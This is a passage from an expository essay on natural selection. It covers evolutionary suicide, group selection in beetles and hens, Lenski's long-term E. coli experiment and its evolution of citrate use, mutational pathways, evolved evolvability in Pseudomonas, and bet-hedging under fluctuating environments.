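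| Birth rate *b* | Density at which the population settles | Density below which it dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.89 | none | it dies out from any density |

In the third row, births and deaths are both 0.65 at a density of 2.5, so the population is steady. A slightly larger mutant appears with a birth rate *b* of 0.89. Because its neighbors are smaller, it loses only 0.09*N* to competition instead of 0.1*N*. Its births are 0.636 and its deaths are 0.625, so it spreads.

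Once the mutants are common, their neighbors are as large as they are, and competition reduces their growth rate by the full 0.1*N*. Their deaths then exceed their births at every density. Selection has replaced a type that could sustain itself with one that could increase in number only among smaller animals, and the population dies out.

This outcome requires a sudden drop in the density that the population can sustain. Here that density falls from above 2 straight to zero as *b* passes 0.90. If it instead shrank smoothly to zero as body size increased, individuals near the boundary would have almost no neighbors to compete with, so winning contests would bring almost no benefit. A mutant could then spread only if it was viable by itself, and selection would push body size back from the boundary.

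A population can still decline dangerously without such a drop. In a model by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, body size keeps increasing and the population keeps shrinking without reaching zero, until a run of bad luck kills the remaining animals. In another model, the population collapses to a second, much lower density, where selection reverses and favors smaller bodies. Dieckmann and Ferrière discuss a model of fishing in which a constant catch selects for fish that mature younger and smaller, which can eventually wipe out the stock.

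Sexual reproduction delays evolutionary suicide in some of these models but does not prevent it. Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated a population in which ten genes affected the competitive trait. With only two variants of each gene, individuals differed so much that the least viable died first, which eased the pressure on the others. The population lingered at the edge of extinction for a while before dying out.

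Models like these show that selection can cause extinction under plausible assumptions, but they don't show how often it does. Field evidence is hard to get because, as Rankin and colleagues point out, biologists can rarely observe a resource that has already collapsed. Surviving species are also a biased sample, since they exclude the lineages that selection drove extinct.

### Beetles bred for small colonies

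Many naturalists once expected animals to avoid such disasters by limiting their own breeding. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that groups whose members did so would avoid exhausting their food and so outlast groups that overbred. *On THE FALSE ALLURE OF GROUP SELECTION* (Tooby, 2023) counts this view among the misconceptions that biologists cleared away by focusing on selection among genes. An animal that breeds less than its neighbors leaves fewer copies of its genes, so restraint tends to disappear within each group even if it helps the group.

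In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Michael Wade created conditions that should have favored restraint if anything could. He kept flour beetles in separate colonies, each started with 16 adults, and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he started the next round from the smallest colonies, and in another from the largest. In a control series each colony supplied its own successor, so selection could act only within colonies.

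*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, the colonies Wade selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those he selected for small size averaged 20. The control colonies, which he did not select for size, shrank from over 200 adults to about 50. Competition within colonies had therefore reduced their numbers, and selecting the largest colonies largely offset this decline.

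Wade traced the differences partly to cannibalism, along with changes in the number of eggs, development time, and body weight. Flour beetles eat eggs and other young in their own colony. A cannibal gets food and removes competitors' offspring, so selection within a colony can favor cannibalism. When Wade also selected for small colonies, both kinds of selection could favor cannibalism, whereas a beetle that laid fewer eggs would leave fewer offspring than its neighbors.

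In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky uses this case to criticize how earlier naturalists reasoned. He argues that they began with the appealing idea of foxes that bred only as fast as the supply of rabbits allowed, then looked for a process that would produce it, and that if they had asked without preconceptions what selection for small groups would favor, they would have thought of animals eating one another's young. The criticism is fair, but cannibalism was only part of what changed in Wade's beetles. They also laid fewer eggs, which may look more like the restraint the naturalists expected.

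Wade selected for low numbers, regardless of how the beetles achieved them. A planner that wanted small colonies would have had the beetles lay fewer eggs, so that they didn't waste resources on young they would later eat. If its purpose was to prevent famine, it would have limited breeding only when food was running short.

### When selection among groups works

Wade's experiment is also evidence for group selection, because the colonies responded strongly in both directions. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Charles Goodnight, Wade's student, reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection was effective in every one.

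The best-known practical success involved hens, which peck one another in crowded cages, often fatally. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most can favor birds that do well at their cagemates' expense. In an experiment that began in 1982, the geneticist William Muir housed each family of hens together and selected or rejected whole families. He reported in 1996 that annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the third. Over the experiment, yearly production rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen initially placed in a cage. Most of the gain came from hens living longer (average survival rose from 169 to 348 days), but the surviving hens also laid more often.

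The hens in each of Muir's cages were related, so inclusive fitness can also explain the result. A hen that left her sisters alone helped copies of her own genes. Muir also acted as a planner, since he chose to select for the output of the whole cage and kept aggressive hens in failing cages from breeding. Wild groups have no breeder to do this, so selection among them depends on how quickly groups die out or found new ones and how much they differ genetically.

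Nowak gives a simple condition for a model in which groups split when they grow too large and each new group replaces another. If cooperating costs an individual *c* and gives someone else *b*, cooperation can evolve when

*b* ÷ *c* > 1 + *n* ÷ *m*,

where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. With 100 groups of up to 10 members, the benefit has to exceed only 1.1 times the cost. With 10 groups of up to 100 members, it must exceed 11 times the cost. The condition assumes weak selection and groups that rarely split, but it makes clear why small groups help. Yudkowsky cites a model in which altruism that costs more than 10 percent of fitness spreads only if groups have about five members, which he considers implausible for foxes that restrain their breeding.

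Bacteria can meet such conditions more easily, because a few cells can found a whole population. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reduced *Myxococcus* populations to either a small or a larger number of founders and tracked four cooperative traits. The severe reductions favored only growth and the formation of fruiting bodies, so a population structure that favors cooperation doesn't favor every cooperative trait.

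Selection among groups can therefore protect a population from the harmful effects of selection within it, but only if earlier groups have already failed because they lacked the protective trait. Like the selection that produced dormant seeds, it acts on past results.

### Mother Nature as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has long defended describing selection as if it were an agent, which he calls Mother Nature. His "intentional stance" means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One of his examples is a ground-nesting bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches. The predator follows her, expecting an easy meal, and leaves her chicks alone. This trick has a good rationale even if the bird doesn't understand it. Dennett says Mother Nature recognized the rationale, by which he means that nobody did.

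In reply, von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs explain nothing. We need beliefs to explain a person's actions partly because beliefs can be wrong. A driver who wants to stop may press the clutch, mistaking it for the brake. To say that Mother Nature "believes" good eyesight helps an animal survive can only mean that animals with better eyesight tend to live longer. This "belief" could be false only by accident, for example if lightning struck the animals that saw best. Such accidents average out over many generations, so we can always replace "she chose this trait because she believed it was better for reproduction" with "this trait spread because it was better for reproduction".

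After the air cleared, selection was already favoring light peppered moths while dark ones, which no longer matched the bark, were still common. A defender of Dennett could point to such harmful adaptations as apparent outdated beliefs, in this case that the trees were black, but selection was not guided by that mistaken belief, since it favored the light moths.

Evolutionary suicide is a harder test because selection favors a mutant that will destroy the population. By von Bülow's criterion, Mother Nature's "belief" about the larger animal in the Gyllenberg and Parvinen model was still true, because that animal did reproduce better than its neighbors when it spread. Selection involves no prediction of what will happen once the mutant is common, so the population's extinction is not a failed prediction.

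Von Bülow also doubts that anyone could assign natural selection a sensible goal for life as a whole, since it improves both predators' hunting and their prey's ability to escape. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *An Alien God*, where he counts a separate "evolution" for each breeding population. Von Bülow proposes a more modest "selection stance" for each population, which assumes only that a process keeps favoring some quality, which increases in the long run. For natural selection, that quality is the ability to reproduce better than others in the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors have more of this ability than cooperators, even as everyone reproduces less.

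He concedes that we still need Dennett's approach to understand why the broken-wing trick works. But in that case we apply it to the bird and the predator, whose behavior can depend on what each perceives, not to the process that shaped them.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha makes the same distinction between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating selection as one. Okasha finds the first more defensible, provided that the organism's traits work together toward a single goal. Most of a mouse's genes work together in this way, but the *t*-haplotype does not.

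Treating an organism as an agent and treating selection as an agent need separate justifications, as trees in a crowded forest illustrate. We can predict much of a tree's growth by treating it as if it wanted light. If we treated selection as the agent, we would have to say that it preferred trees to bushes that made three times as much seed. That preference would add nothing to an explanation based on competition between neighboring plants.

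## Bacteria evolving in the laboratory for decades

Selection ruined the populations in the prisoner's dilemma and the body-size model because each organism's surroundings included its competitors, which changed under selection. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that restores the surroundings every day. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each day someone moves 0.1 milliliters of each culture into 9.9 milliliters of fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. Recovering from this hundredfold dilution takes about 6.6 doublings, so each day adds about 6.6 generations. Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the experiment reached 82,000 generations in Texas before returning to Michigan.

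Unlike Wade with his beetles, Lenski doesn't choose which lineages continue, because a random one percent of each culture is transferred by pipette. The founding strain is strictly asexual, so every change in a flask comes from mutation, selection and chance.

Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so bacteria can compete against their own ancestors. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The two competitors differ in a harmless marker that makes their colonies red or white. The researchers mix them in equal amounts, count colonies from a sample, let the mixture grow, and count again. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the ancestor multiplies 50-fold in a day and its descendant 150-fold, the descendant's fitness is ln 150 ÷ ln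 50, or about 1.28. The descendant grows about 28 percent faster and has three times as many offspring after a day.

### A rise that slows but continues

Michael Wiser and colleagues had earlier followed fitness for 50,000 generations and fitted two curves to it. If *t* is the number of generations, the curves are

- fitness = 1 + 0.7007*t* ÷ (*t* + 4,431), which never exceeds about 1.70
- fitness = (1 + 0.00515*t*)^0.095, a power law with no upper limit.

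Both curves rise steeply and then flatten. The power law gives a fitness of about 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.70 after 50,000. To tell the curves apart, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first curve predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 percent and the power law 3.9 percent. The actual gain averaged 5.1 percent, and fitness rose in all nine populations. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* says that a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected these bacteria to reach their optimum within a few thousand generations.

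Fitness could plausibly keep rising ever more slowly without reaching a limit, although no finite record can prove that it will. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a power law follows from a simple model with two assumptions: lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and a beneficial mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fitter.

This experiment is a good case for an objective function. In hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population, researchers found no sign of a rock-paper-scissors pattern, so a single number per type predicted the winners, which isn't possible for lizard colors. The daily transfer helps because the bacteria can exhaust their broth but can't leave it permanently worse for their descendants. The number is only an approximation, though. Lenski's group had expected each winner to eliminate its rivals, but Michigan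 State University notes that branches with different mutations often coexisted in one flask for long periods. Researchers also calculate the number by counting colonies, and it isn't represented anywhere in the flask.

### How long a good mutation takes

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay from 2007, Yudkowsky uses two standard formulas to argue that selection is a slow and wasteful way to search. The first is Haldane's 2*s*, the chance that a new mutation with advantage *s* establishes itself, which is 6 percent for a 3 percent advantage. The second gives the time a successful mutation needs to take over a population of *N* individuals:

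generations to take over = 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*.

For a 3 percent advantage among 100,000 individuals, this comes to 768 generations. The formula follows from the beetle arithmetic, in which each generation multiplies the ratio of mutants to others by 1 + *s*. That ratio starts near 1 to *N* and must reach about *N* to 1, so it has to grow by a factor of *N*², and ln(*N*²) is 2 ln(*N*). The mutation takes half of the 768 generations to go from one copy to half the population. Population size has little effect, since a population five times as large would need only 875 generations.

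A successful mutation can take longer to arise than to spread. In a population of a million, a particular change that occurs once in 100 million births turns up about once in 100 generations. If each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading, the first successful one arrives after about 1,700 generations on average and then needs another 920 to take over.

Yudkowsky adds that parts that depend on one another take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to organisms that also have gene A. While A is in 1 percent of a sexual population, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of becoming established is one in 1,000. Once every organism has A, that chance rises to one in ten.

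### The population that came to use citrate

Lenski's broth also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this to a 1950 recipe, in which extra citrate helped penicillin kill unwanted bacteria when isolating mutants. Later laboratories kept using the recipe even though they didn't need the citrate. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, so the bacteria in all twelve flasks left it unused for about 30,000 generations.

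Around generation 31,000, cells in one flask began to use citrate. Blount (2012) reports that their descendants became dominant after generation 33,000 and that the population grew several-fold, although cells that couldn't use it persisted.

The change took two main steps. *E. coli* has a gene for a pump that imports citrate, but the gene is normally active only without oxygen. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of the gene next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. This alone helped little, because the pump must export succinate or a similar nutrient in exchange for the citrate it imports. A later mutation turned on another pump that recovers the succinate, which let the cells use all the citrate.

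In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. They revived frozen cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate users arose from 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or from 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations, but later samples sometimes produced them. If the only obstacle had been one extremely rare mutation, the starting point should not have mattered. Earlier mutations in this population had evidently made citrate use more likely to evolve.

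Leon and colleagues then measured what the first step would have been worth at different times. They inserted an active copy of the pump gene into strains from the first 31,500 generations and competed each altered strain against a matching one without it. Along the lineage that eventually used citrate, they found these effects:

| Strains | Effect of the first step on fitness |
|---|---|
| Ancestor and early generations | +1.7% |
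| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% |

The first step was thus slightly useful at the start, with an advantage of about 1 percent in the ancestor, near the limit of what such tests can detect. But other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and their carriers would have displaced any early citrate user. Some of these glucose mutations then changed the cell's metabolism in a way that made an active citrate pump harmful. Further mutations later removed the harm, probably including some that helped the cells use acetate, a waste product of glucose metabolism. By then the remaining improvements on glucose were so small that a 2.4 percent advantage could compete with them.

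Leon and colleagues call such trajectories "short-sighted". For thousands of generations, selection favored small gains in glucose use while a much larger supply of food lay in the same flask. For part of that time, mutations it had favored earlier blocked the bacteria from evolving to use that food. The mutations that later removed this obstacle spread for other reasons, so their usefulness in a second domain was accidental.

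Other laboratories have obtained citrate users within weeks by starving *E. coli* in the presence of citrate. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that the long delay in Lenski's experiment misleadingly suggests that citrate use depends on history. The fast experiments show that citrate use is not inherently hard to evolve, but they changed what selection favored. A starving cell can't grow at all unless it imports citrate, so even a poor citrate pump gives it a decisive advantage, whatever other mutations it carries. The fast experiments also don't explain why later samples from Lenski's flask produced citrate users more often than earlier ones under the same conditions. Minnich and Hovde themselves note that no further citrate users have appeared in Lenski's experiment.

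### Five mutations in 120 orders

Researchers have checked every direct route between two versions of an antibiotic resistance gene, which makes an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related drugs. Five mutations together raise resistance to one of these drugs, cefotaxime, about 100,000-fold, and they can occur in 120 different orders. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured each one's resistance. Only 18 of the 120 orders raise resistance at every step.

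The other 102 fail because a mutation's effect depends on which others are already present. One of the five, G238S, makes the enzyme better at destroying the drug but also less stable. Another, M182T, makes it more stable. The original enzyme is stable enough that M182T by itself doesn't raise resistance, so selection can't add it first. After G238S, M182T raises resistance from 1.4 to 32 micrograms of drug per milliliter.

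Under the study's simplest assumptions, the most likely path raises resistance from 0.088 to 1.4, then 360, 2,100, 2,900 and finally 4,100. Weinreich and colleagues estimate that half of all populations would follow two to four of the 18 open paths. The title of their paper stresses how few paths there are, but a population needs only one. Every combination with fewer than all five mutations can be improved by at least one mutation, so the fitness landscape has a single peak and selection can reach it from any combination.

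The count also depends on what qualifies as a path. Weinreich and colleagues assumed that a mutation with no effect never spreads. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, found that allowing neutral steps opens considerably more routes. Allowing detours, on which a mutation appears and later reverts, gives 18 billion possible routes, but only 27 of them rise at every step. Wu and colleagues add that such studies tried only two of the twenty amino acids at each position in the protein. Trying more of them might reveal ways around some of the blocked steps.

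### The engineer's afternoon

Yudkowsky contrasts this with the work of a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can make a part because they expect to need it for another part they haven't designed yet. They can change several parts together, learn from a single test, and focus on the component causing trouble. They can also copy one another's designs, whereas foxes can't copy a new venom that evolves in snakes.

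Yudkowsky bases the contrast between selection and people on how they search, not on a difference in their goals. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he writes that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, so calling either one an optimization process is an approximation.

Yudkowsky also accepts that selection can build machinery whose parts need one another, and *The Wonder of Evolution* describes how. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone, and then gene B, which is useful only with A, spreads too. A modified version of A then comes to depend on B, and after a few more rounds, removing any piece breaks the whole. Yudkowsky's example is DNA and the proteins that cells build from it, neither of which is any use without the other. They likely began with RNA, a related molecule that can do both jobs, though badly. The mutations G238S and M182T follow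 the first two steps of this pattern, since M182T became useful only once G238S was present.

What selection can't do is begin with a part that pays off only later, and citrate shows how much this can cost. *E. coli* needs very few changes to use it. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that strains rebuilt with just the two mutations, the duplicated pump gene and the one that recovers succinate, can use citrate fully. An engineer who understood the cell could have made both changes on the first day. (The engineers in this case knew which two to make because the bacteria had already found them.)

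Readers raised several objections in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. One was that 768 rounds of trial and error are not a great drawback if each round takes little time and few resources. This is a fair point about bacteria in a flask, but less so about animals that take years to mature. Another reader compared timing the spread of a single gene to judging a nervous system by one of its dendrites, the branches on which a nerve cell receives signals. This leads to the more serious objection that selection works on many genes at once.

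### Many genes at once

A mutation of this kind takes 768 generations to spread, but that doesn't limit how many can spread at once. If a successful one starts every ten generations in a sexual population, about 77 are spreading at any moment and one finishes every ten generations. Yudkowsky's gene B can also start spreading before A finishes. When A has reached half the population, B has an average advantage of 2.5 percent and a 5 percent chance of establishing itself.

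Asexual organisms lose much of this benefit. If two cells acquire different beneficial mutations, their descendants compete, and one mutation disappears unless it arises again in the surviving lineage. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes between individuals, can put both into one descendant. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested this in *E. coli* by adding a ring of DNA that carries genes from cell to cell. Recombination sped up adaptation at both low and high mutation rates, but the increase was about three times as large at the high rate, where beneficial mutations had to compete. *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* describes a strain engineered to recombine continually. With a raised mutation rate as well, the strain reached a target level of resistance to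 one antibiotic about 41 percent sooner than the next-best strain. Without the raised rate, improvement began only after a long delay, because there were too few mutations to combine.

Some gene transfer even crosses species. Some *E. coli* found on farms and in clinics can use citrate when oxygen is present, thanks to transporter genes presumably acquired from other bacteria. Lenski's sealed, asexual populations had no other bacteria to acquire genes from. Yudkowsky's remark about snakes and foxes holds well for animals but much less well for microbes.

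These results show that selection is faster than the figure for a single gene suggests, and Yudkowsky himself counts sex among the rare inventions that improved the process of selection. But recombination doesn't give selection an engineer's ability to plan. It brings together mutations that are each useful already. If two mutations are harmful apart and useful only together, mating also separates them, as it kept breaking up the matched gene pairs of the imaginary fungus.

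### Crossing a small valley

Very large populations can reach such a pair another way. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* describes pairs of mutations that each lower fitness alone but do no harm together. In a small population, the first mutation may spread to every cell by chance, but in a large one it almost never does. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* explains that it doesn't need to, because a few cells in a large population always carry the first mutation, and one of them may acquire the second before its line dies out. Theorists call this stochastic tunneling.

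Large populations cross fitness valleys much faster than small ones. Suppose the first mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent, both together raise it by 5 percent, and any particular mutation occurs once in 100 million births. Among a trillion bacteria, 10,000 cells acquire the first mutation each generation. Selection removes their descendants slowly enough that about a million carriers are alive at any time. One of these carriers gains the second mutation roughly once in 100 generations, and its lineage has a 10 percent chance of surviving. The population therefore crosses the valley in about 1,000 generations, while a population of a million would need about a billion generations.

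So the reply is correct for small valleys and huge populations. But only one cell in a million carries the harmful mutation, so average fitness barely changes, and there would be just as many carriers if no useful second mutation existed. The reply therefore doesn't show that selection accepts a loss for the sake of a later gain. In Lenski's flask, the population seems to have got past the citrate valley another way, after mutations with other benefits made the first step harmless again.

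Combinations that need more mutations quickly become unreachable. If the pair also reduced fitness by 1 percent and the set became useful only with a third mutation, the trillion bacteria would need about a billion generations instead of 1,000. Each additional mutation needed before the set became useful would multiply the wait by another million. A programmer who changes a hundred parts together avoids this multiplication because only the finished design has to work.

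## Bacteria that evolved to anticipate change

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, report that a bacterium evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates about 10,000 times faster than before, and that these mutations produce the form the cells will need next. The change increased the population's evolvability, meaning its capacity to produce useful heritable variation. This is probably the best laboratory evidence against the claim that selection cannot prepare a population for future needs. Lenski's experiment, which used a different bacterium, gave no sign that it could.

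### Switching back and forth

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* takes two forms in an unshaken tube of broth, and each creates conditions that favor the other. One form makes cellulose, which holds the cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and lives in the mats that the first form builds. Once this second form has used up the oxygen in the broth, cells that can build a mat at the surface have the advantage.

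The researchers started each tube with one form, and the lineage had to produce the other by mutation. Mat-builders had six days to do this and the other form had three. The researchers spread a sample on a plate, picked a single colony of the new form and used it to start the next tube. Because only one colony went forward, each switch needed a fresh mutation. If the plate had no colony of the required form, the lineage counted as extinct, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

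They ran four sets of eight lineages over three years, with these results:

| Set | What happened | Mutation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | A mutation disabled a DNA repair gene | About 300 times higher across the genome |
| B | A short sequence in one gene began to multiply | About 10,000 times higher in that gene, unchanged across the genome |
| C | A mutation disabled a different repair gene | About 350 times higher across the genome |
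| D | All the lineages died out at the 48th switch | – |

Faster mutation helped sets A and C keep switching, but it also produces more harmful mutations in all other genes, a problem that set B avoided.

Set B went through 80 switches. At first, the mutations that caused them were scattered over many genes. Many lineages reached dead ends, because a cell that switches by destroying a gene may be unable to switch back. Eventually, mutations in one regulatory gene accounted for 59 percent of all switches. Most of these mutations changed the number of copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence near the start of the gene.

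When this gene works, the cell makes no cellulose. Cells read a gene's letters in groups of three, so one extra copy of the seven letters shifts every later group and disables the gene. Deleting the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does adding two more, because three extra copies have 21 letters, a multiple of three. Copying errors that add or remove copies are common in repeated DNA, where the two strands can separate and rejoin one repeat out of place. These errors become more frequent as the number of repeats grows. With one extra copy, the gene's reading frame shifted about 450 times as often as in the ancestor, and with five extra copies, more than 10,000 times as often.

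Before the final lineages began using the repeats, their shared ancestor had gained 24 mutations in or near this gene, each of which caused a switch. Some had damaged the gene's product, and others had compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as in the original strain. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to errors, which made the first duplication more likely.

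### Selection among lineages

Selection inside a tube could favor each of these mutations for its immediate effect. It would not have favored an extra copy of the seven letters over any other mutation that disabled the gene, because both produced a mat-builder. At the next switch, however, cells with the extra copy were about five times as likely to survive (the margin of error runs from about two to 13). As the repeats took over, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26 percent to 10 percent. If those risks stayed constant, a lineage would have a 5 percent chance of surviving ten switches at the higher risk and a 35 percent chance at the lower one.

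In a second experiment, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only a day for each switch. On the first day, cells could repair the gene by losing the extra copy or by gaining more. Most lineages lost it, and every one of those died out the next day. The lineages that had gained copies replaced them, and after ten switches the survivors had eight extra copies on average and as many as 16.

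Selection on the first day therefore allowed both changes without favoring the one needed on the second day, and most lineages evolved the fatal one. The population ended up with the right change because the lineages without it died on the second day. This is selection among groups, like Muir's selection of whole families of hens, and in both cases people enforced it. The researchers call their procedure contrived and expect such strict conditions to be rare in nature.

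Disease-causing bacteria may meet these conditions, however. A host's immune system repeatedly attacks whatever form the bacteria currently have, and only a few cells may pass from one host to the next. In genes that affect their contact with the host, many of these bacteria have repeats very similar to those that evolved in the laboratory.

Evolvability can also evolve without such strict selection among lineages. The biologist Andreas Wagner (2022) notes that selection on a mutation's future effects is usually weak, but that some mutations raise both fitness and evolvability. The repeats had a side benefit of this kind. In set B, when mat-builders switched to the other form through the repeats, 21 percent of the switches came with an additional mutation, compared with 6 percent when they switched without using the repeats. Cells that switched early apparently had more time to improve in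 other ways, and some of the additional mutations raised fitness.

### Wet years and dry years

Selection over one day and over two days favored different bacteria. The same conflict can arise without new mutations if the weather varies. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely and come in random order. A risky plant does very well in wet years and badly in dry ones, while a steady plant does moderately well in both. A third type produces half risky seeds and half steady seeds.

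| Type | Offspring in a wet year | Offspring in a dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
| Steady | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.095 |
| Half of each | 2.1 | 0.65 | 1.375 | 1.17 |

One wet year and one dry year together multiply the number of risky plants by 0.9 and the number of steady plants by 1.2. After ten wet years and ten dry years, 1,000 risky plants have become about 350, and 1,000 steady plants have become about 6,200. The risky type eventually dies out, even though it has the highest expected number of offspring in any single year.

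Averaged over every possible 20-year sequence, the risky type grows more than 20,000-fold. But most of that growth comes from sequences with at least 17 wet years, which have about a one in 800 chance, and a real population goes through only one sequence. If the risky and steady types start with equal numbers, the risky type's chance of being ahead is 50 percent after one year, about 25 percent after 20 years and 10 percent after 100, so the number that best predicts which type will be ahead depends on how many years have passed.

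Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, explain that the type with the highest geometric mean fitness will come to dominate if the population is large and can grow without crowding. In a small population, such as reef fish competing for a few sites, a rare variant's chance of taking over may predict the outcome better than the geometric mean does.

Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, found that two types can have the same geometric mean fitness but different chances of surviving 100 generations. They simulated populations that started with 100 individuals and had a geometric mean of 0.95, so all would eventually die out. A larger share survived 100 generations when growth varied more from year to year.

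The plant that splits its seeds evenly between the two kinds outgrows both of the others in the long run. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging, and dormant seeds are the standard example. *E. coli* does something similar. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about one cell in a million in a fast-growing population stops growing, which lets it survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. The survivors' descendants again produce growing cells and the same small share of dormant ones, so they are not a resistant strain.

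In an earlier laboratory experiment, *P. fluorescens* evolved bet-hedging. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* describes how researchers repeatedly discarded whichever type had started a tube and continued with a new type. In two of twelve lines, a genotype that switched at random between two kinds of colony appeared in the ninth round.

Selection does not reduce the risky type's share before a dry year comes. If the risky and steady types are equally common, a wet year raises the risky type's share to 71 percent, and only a dry year reverses this, just as only droughts favor dormant seeds. Bet-hedging still looks like accepting a loss now for a gain later, because the mixed type has fewer expected offspring next year than the risky type.

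### Each type as a forecast

*Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) proposes that long-run selection in a changing environment maximizes information about that environment. The proposal builds on a known parallel between selection and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities from evidence. Under selection, a type's new share of the population is its old share times its relative fitness. Under Bayes' theorem, a hypothesis's new probability is its old probability times how strongly it predicted the evidence, divided by the average for all the hypotheses. One can therefore treat each type as a hypothesis about the environment and its fitness as a measure of how well it predicted the conditions that occurred.

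The plants show how this works. If we divide all the wet-year numbers by 3.77 and all the dry-year numbers by 1.47, each type's two results add up to 1, like the probabilities in a forecast. The risky type corresponds to a forecast of an 80 percent chance of a wet year, the steady type to 32 percent and the mixed type to 56 percent. The true chance is 50 percent, and the closer a type's forecast is to it, the faster the type grows. The general equation is

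long-run growth rate = richness of the environment − unpredictability of the environment − error in the type's forecast.

Richness is the average logarithm of the numbers we divided by. The unpredictability is the environment's entropy, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Only the error differs between types, so selection favors the type with the most accurate forecast. An observer works out each forecast from the plants' numbers of offspring, and the plants themselves do not calculate it.

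The equation is exact only for asexual types with separate generations and no mutation or random drift. It also assumes that the odds of each condition stay the same. This is true of the weather in this example but not of the rivals a lizard faces.

The conversion into forecasts also limits the principle. A plant that left 1 offspring in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one would convert to two numbers that add up to only 0.61, but the probabilities in a forecast must add up to 1. This plant does worse than the steady type in any weather, so a bad forecast cannot be the reason. As it stands, the principle explains which way of spreading risk wins but not why one type is more productive than another in all conditions.

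Bettencourt and colleagues also claim that the mix of types comes to match the environment, so that if one condition occurs 70 percent of the time, 70 percent of the population ends up suited to it. That does not follow from selection alone. In their example, a type doubles in number when conditions suit it and halves when they don't. Over ten generations, seven of which suit the first type, that type grows 16-fold and the other shrinks to a sixteenth. If this continues, the second type disappears instead of settling at 30 percent.

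A population can keep matching its environment if each condition lasts long enough for the type suited to it to take over and mutation keeps resupplying the other type. The surviving *P. fluorescens* lineages met both requirements, so the principle fits them well. It does not describe a function that selection increases in every population.

### Evolution as learning

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue more broadly that selection can accumulate information from past environments that directs later evolution, much as a neural network learns from examples. A network learns through small changes to the connections between its units. Similarly, genes affect one another's activity, and mutations can strengthen or weaken those effects.

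Watson (2016), in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, illustrates this with an animal's legs. If forelegs and hind legs vary independently, a taller animal needs several mutations, and an animal with only some of them has mismatched legs. If one mutation lengthens all the legs together, each step toward a taller animal can be useful.

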